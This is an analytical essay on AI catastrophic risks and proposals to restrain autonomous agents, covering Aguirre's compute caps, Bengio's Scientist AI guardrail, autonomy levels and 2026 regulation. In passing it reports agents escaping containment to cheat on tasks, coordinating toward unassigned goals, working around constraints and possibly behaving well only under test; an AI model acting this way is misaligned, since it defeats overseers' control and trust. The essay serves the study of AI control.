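Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let the process go so far. He objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the drift worse but none that slows it, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI well before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but say much less about how a political conflict might unfold. Such a conflict could lead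 to limits on automation, but it could also make governments more eager to automate their armies and police.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Davidson's advice to respond to problems as they emerge therefore works only while elections, courts or strikes can still change what institutions do.

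### Comparing the dangers

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. The table compares this risk with the other routes and with loss of control to a self-directed agent.

| Danger | Who must intend harm? | Possible warning | Safeguards that help |
|---|---|---|---|
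| Misuse | A person or group | Tests may reveal the ability; an attacker can prepare in secret | Refusals, vetted access, screening of DNA orders |
| Seizure of power | A leader or faction | Automation of police and armies; removal of legal limits | Divided control of AI, audits for secret loyalties, systems that refuse illegal orders |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nobody | Probably years of falling wages and weaker public control | Shared ownership, taxation, protected human decisions |
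| Loss of control to a self-directed agent | The agent; no person has to | Odd behaviour in tests or use, unless the agent hides its goals | Testing for unintended goals, monitoring, limits on access, shutdown |

Some safeguards work against both human attackers and a self-directed agent. Storing a model's files securely makes it harder for a thief to steal them and for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. Screening DNA orders and repairing software flaws help protect against attacks by either a person or an agent. Audits for hidden goals could reveal an aim that emerged in training or a loyalty that somebody planted.

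Other safeguards address only one kind of danger. Limiting access to vetted users keeps a dangerous ability from most malicious users, but it does nothing about a model's own goals, and it leaves fewer people in control of the strongest systems. Taxes and shared ownership could preserve people's influence in an automated economy, but they would not stop a hostile agent or a terrorist.

Making AI obedient reduces the risk that it will pursue its own goals, but it also makes the AI more useful to people who want to misuse it. Developers therefore train models to refuse some instructions. A shutdown switch can stop a runaway agent, but it won't stop a coup if the plotters control the switch. Requiring several independent institutions to approve the most dangerous uses would make a coup harder, and might also help them notice an agent acting on its own. A coup attempt could increase the risk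 of an agent doing so. As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out, plotters who replaced people with AI would have to trust it to hand power back to them, with few people left to control it.

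## Can societies choose tools and hold back from self-directed agents?

Other safeguards would keep people from building a self-directed general agent in the first place. Anthony Aguirre wants laws that stop companies from combining the most dangerous properties in one system. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to give companies something safer to build. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that agents should always stay under some human control. None of these proposals applies only to systems with their own goals, so all of them also affect the agents of 2026, which mostly work on goals that people assign.

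### Aguirre's limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants to keep companies from combining all three and encourage them to build "tools" with at most two. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but does only one job, while a question-answering system may be general and highly capable but can do little independently.

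Aguirre uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky did. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, includes competent agents among its examples of tools if they are narrow and controllable. He thinks tools can still be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

He would enforce the limit with four measures. The figures count arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computing power.

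| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers report the computing power behind any model above 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 operations a second in use |
| Caps | No model's output may draw on more than 10^27 operations in total, or on more than 10^20 a second |
| Liability | Developers of systems with all three properties pay for the harm they cause even if nobody was at fault |
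| Licences | Requirements rise with capability, up to numerical safety guarantees before development begins |

The reporting threshold for use is equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap is equivalent to roughly 100,000. A company could escape the stricter liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe. It would then be liable only for its own faults, as most companies are. American law already applies strict liability to people who transport explosives and other very hazardous materials.

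Governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make advanced chips. ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes security features like those that let people lock a stolen phone. A chip might need a new licence after a set amount of work, so a regulator could shut a model down by withholding the licence. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where the chip is. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

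Fixed caps would allow more capable systems as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a cap set in March 2025, when this version of the essay appeared, would have to be about five times lower by December 2026 to block the same level of ability. He also accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous general systems that fall short of superintelligence. For those systems, he relies mainly on liability and licences.

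### A scientist that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They propose training a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only report probabilities. It could be as general as Karnofsky's "tool-AGI".

The design has two parts. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that fit well and are simple. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, a theory that is ten bits shorter than an equally good rival gets 1,024 times as much. The inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

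probability of an answer = sum over theories of (weight of the theory × probability it gives the answer)

Suppose one theory about a new chemical has 60% of the weight and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, while another has 40% and implies a 50% chance. The inference machine would calculate the risk as 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50%, or 20.6%. A system that used only the likelier theory would calculate 1% and might approve the chemical. Nobody can list every theory, so in practice a neural network would learn to approximate this average, partly from examples that the world model generates.

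In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He blames much of the bad behaviour of current systems on training them to imitate people and win their approval.

A later version of the design tries to remove both causes. If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the training data record that the blogger wrote it, and the system has to estimate whether the drug is safe. The system can therefore learn from what people write without learning to write as they do. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem this is meant to prevent with a footballer who predicts that his own team will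 lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Yudkowsky's hopeless medical forecast worked similarly.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, also describes how the system could act as a guardrail. In its example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, it estimates a 30% chance that doing so would lead to harm, and compares this with the risk of harm if it did not answer. The increase exceeds the permitted limit, so the system withholds the prediction.

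The same check could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system might get around it. Small risks would also add up. If the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, an agent that took 1,000 such actions could have almost a 10% chance of causing one. The guardrail would therefore have to judge whole plans as well as single steps.

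### What LawZero has built

LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their central result has the form:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with similar training scores, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the theorem does not supply actual values. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a serious catastrophe would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such a pattern.

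LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but provides no finished algorithm. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors that interact, or agents that people build around a predictor. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

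*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported in July 2026 that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be (Patriquin, 2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power for training the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). In November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model.

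Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. The first use of Scientist AI would therefore be to supervise agents, not replace them. Starting with supervision may be realistic, but it could also make companies more willing to give agents freedom. LawZero is itself researching ways to build agents on top of its predictor.

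### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of autonomy and object only to developing systems at the highest. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths that people wrote, then selects functions and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

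Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and earlier research and concluded that people face greater risks as they hand over more control. A wrong answer may lead a simple system to choose the wrong tool, but an agent that takes many steps can build on its mistake. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also do more damage if the agent has wide access. Some benefits also increase with autonomy, because the agent needs less help. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits, and that safety is the strongest reason not to make systems fully autonomous.

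On the paper's scale, the coding agents of 2026 are already at the top, because they write and run new code all day. But the paper also defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to one folder, with no internet access, might count as semi-autonomous. That classification depends on whether the constraints hold, and Anthropic's models worked around several of theirs in 2026.

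The table applies the three proposals to four kinds of system. Some entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Ordinary regulation | Acceptable if its abilities are narrow enough | Acceptable if people set its limits |
| General chat model without tools | Lighter liability, as a passive system | Safer if it explained what people write instead of imitating it | Acceptable |
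| Coding agent of 2026 | Strict liability as it approaches all three properties | A guardrail should check its actions | Depends on its constraints |
| Self-directed general agent | Not to be built until people can control it | Too dangerous to build on current methods | Not to be built |

They differ most on the coding agent, which is the system that companies are actually selling.

### What companies promise

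Microsoft has come closest to endorsing tools over agents. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls for very advanced systems that solve particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". He contrasts them with an unlimited, highly autonomous entity.

The company's products only partly fit this description. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that Suleyman announced seven new models. Most were for specific kinds of work, such as images, voice, transcription and coding, but one was Microsoft's first reasoning model. A model that can reason about many subjects is an obvious starting point for a general agent.

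In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its future models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide development from 2027. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It was asking for feedback, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

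The draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That would rule out much of what Claude did in the incidents of 2026. But a ranking only settles what a model should do when its aims conflict, so a very autonomous agent could comply with the code as long as it gave way whenever a person intervened.

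Microsoft also supplies AI for other companies' agents. Its *AI Code of Conduct*, which sets terms for customers, does not forbid applications that act autonomously but requires strong technical controls on their actions. Anthropic has moved further towards autonomy by making automatic approval the default in Claude Code. Both companies are trying to make agents safer, and neither has promised to stop building them.

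### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most direct objection to Scientist AI is that someone could easily make it act. Bengio and colleagues describe how:

1. A program asks the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. The program carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to the next question and starts again.

This is Karnofsky's two-step scheme with the tool and the execution joined in a loop. The whole system pursues a goal, even though each call to the predictor only returns a probability or an answer.

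*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts a chess program that prefers winning with a classifier that has no preferences. In a related objection, a reader commenting on an online post of the paper pointed out that a classifier could rate chess moves by quality, and that someone could then turn it into a player, without changing the model, by playing the move it rates highest.

Bengio and colleagues can reply that where an agent's goal comes from still matters. In their design, an agent built around the predictor gets its goal from ordinary code that people can inspect, and the predictor has no hidden goal that favours one outcome over another. If this works, it would remove one route to self-directed agents and make a trustworthy guardrail possible, though people could still build agents with assigned goals.

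This reply is good but incomplete. If the program queries the predictor about what a ruthless executive would do, an accurate answer may describe deception, and the program will carry it out. A guardrail could block this, but someone with a copy of the model could remove it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough and also call for laws and treaties. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan, or ones that avoid questions about what to do.

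### Defining the line and checking it

Autonomy is also hard to regulate because a developer can change it after training with a single setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The model's weights and training compute stay the same, so an inspector who verified that a company had obeyed Aguirre's caps would not learn how independently its customers' agents were acting.

His liability rule deals with this better, because a court can examine what a system did. It also gives companies a reason to keep records showing that a system was passive or under control. But courts act slowly and usually after the harm, so Aguirre would let judges halt dangerous training or use in advance. Even so, no fine could compensate people for a catastrophe that destroyed the court or the company.

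A system's own goals are even harder to check, since a model might behave well whenever its inputs look like a test. Combining Aguirre's and Bengio's proposals could help. Aguirre wants chips that can prove which code and data a developer used in training. Bengio's design requires that no part of the training reward a model for the effects of its predictions, and an inspector might be able to confirm this from the chips' record. The record would not show what someone later built around the model, and the developer would have to let the inspector see the code.

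Ordinary companies would need a simpler rule. Aguirre suggests that any guarantee of control should give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do for aircraft. Developers could do this for a small, verified program that shuts an agent down, but nobody can yet do it for the behaviour of a large neural network.

### Rivals and precedents

A limit on self-directed agents may fail even if it is clearly defined, because companies gain speed and customers by removing people from decisions, and countries fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. Aguirre responds that a superhuman general agent would take power from whoever built it, so building one first would not give a company or country the advantage it seeks.

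Suppose a country gains *G* from building a self-directed general agent if it keeps control and loses *L* if it doesn't, and *p* is the chance of losing control. Building the agent is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the loss is 20 times the gain, a 5% chance of losing control is enough to make building it not worthwhile. But if a rival is going to build one anyway, the country faces that risk even if it holds back, and holding back leaves the rival ahead. A government could then decide to build an agent even if it would prefer that nobody had one.

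Aguirre therefore thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, and then agree on ways to verify that the other was keeping to the limit.

States have sometimes held back from developing a technology. Aguirre's best example is that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. He stresses that governments chose this restraint themselves, and that efforts to prevent major powers from developing something they badly want have a poor record. Bengio and colleagues point to scientists' precautions with research that makes viruses more dangerous and with proposals to cool the climate artificially.

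These cases show that restraint is possible, but most involve technologies with few paying customers. Engineered soldiers would take about 20 years to grow up, whereas a company can profit from a more autonomous agent within weeks. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military value. Treaties and inspections have slowed their spread, helped by the difficulty of making enriched uranium, but nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors to discover it. Advanced chips are easier to track than germs, so Aguirre's plan is more likely to be enforceable while powerful AI still needs a lot of chips.

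Governments could also hold back only the most autonomous general agents, while companies profited from specialised agents and from general systems that wait for approval. The smaller the difference in usefulness between the permitted and restricted systems, the less a rival would gain by cheating. A good guardrail or a fast way to approve plans would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, as well as making each system safer. The dangers of misuse and concentrated power would remain.

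### What the law restricts in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats autonomy as a reason for more scrutiny but not for a ban. Its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" include the model's level of autonomy. The Act also presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, the same as Aguirre's reporting threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, but can still sell the models.

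For uses it calls high-risk, such as hiring, the Act requires human oversight suited to the system's autonomy. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI, having little power over American companies and not counting superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The Act also took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, which is slow compared with recent progress in AI.

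The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The first deadlines are for internal safety teams and outside auditors, neither of which limits how independently a system may act. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could include such limits.

In Utah's prescription pilots, the state decides when an AI may act without a doctor's prior approval, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want. Regulators can set such a rule because a prescription is a well-defined action with a known person responsible for it. A general agent may write code, send money and contact strangers in the same hour, so regulators would have to specify which of those actions need approval, and someone would have to be available to give it.
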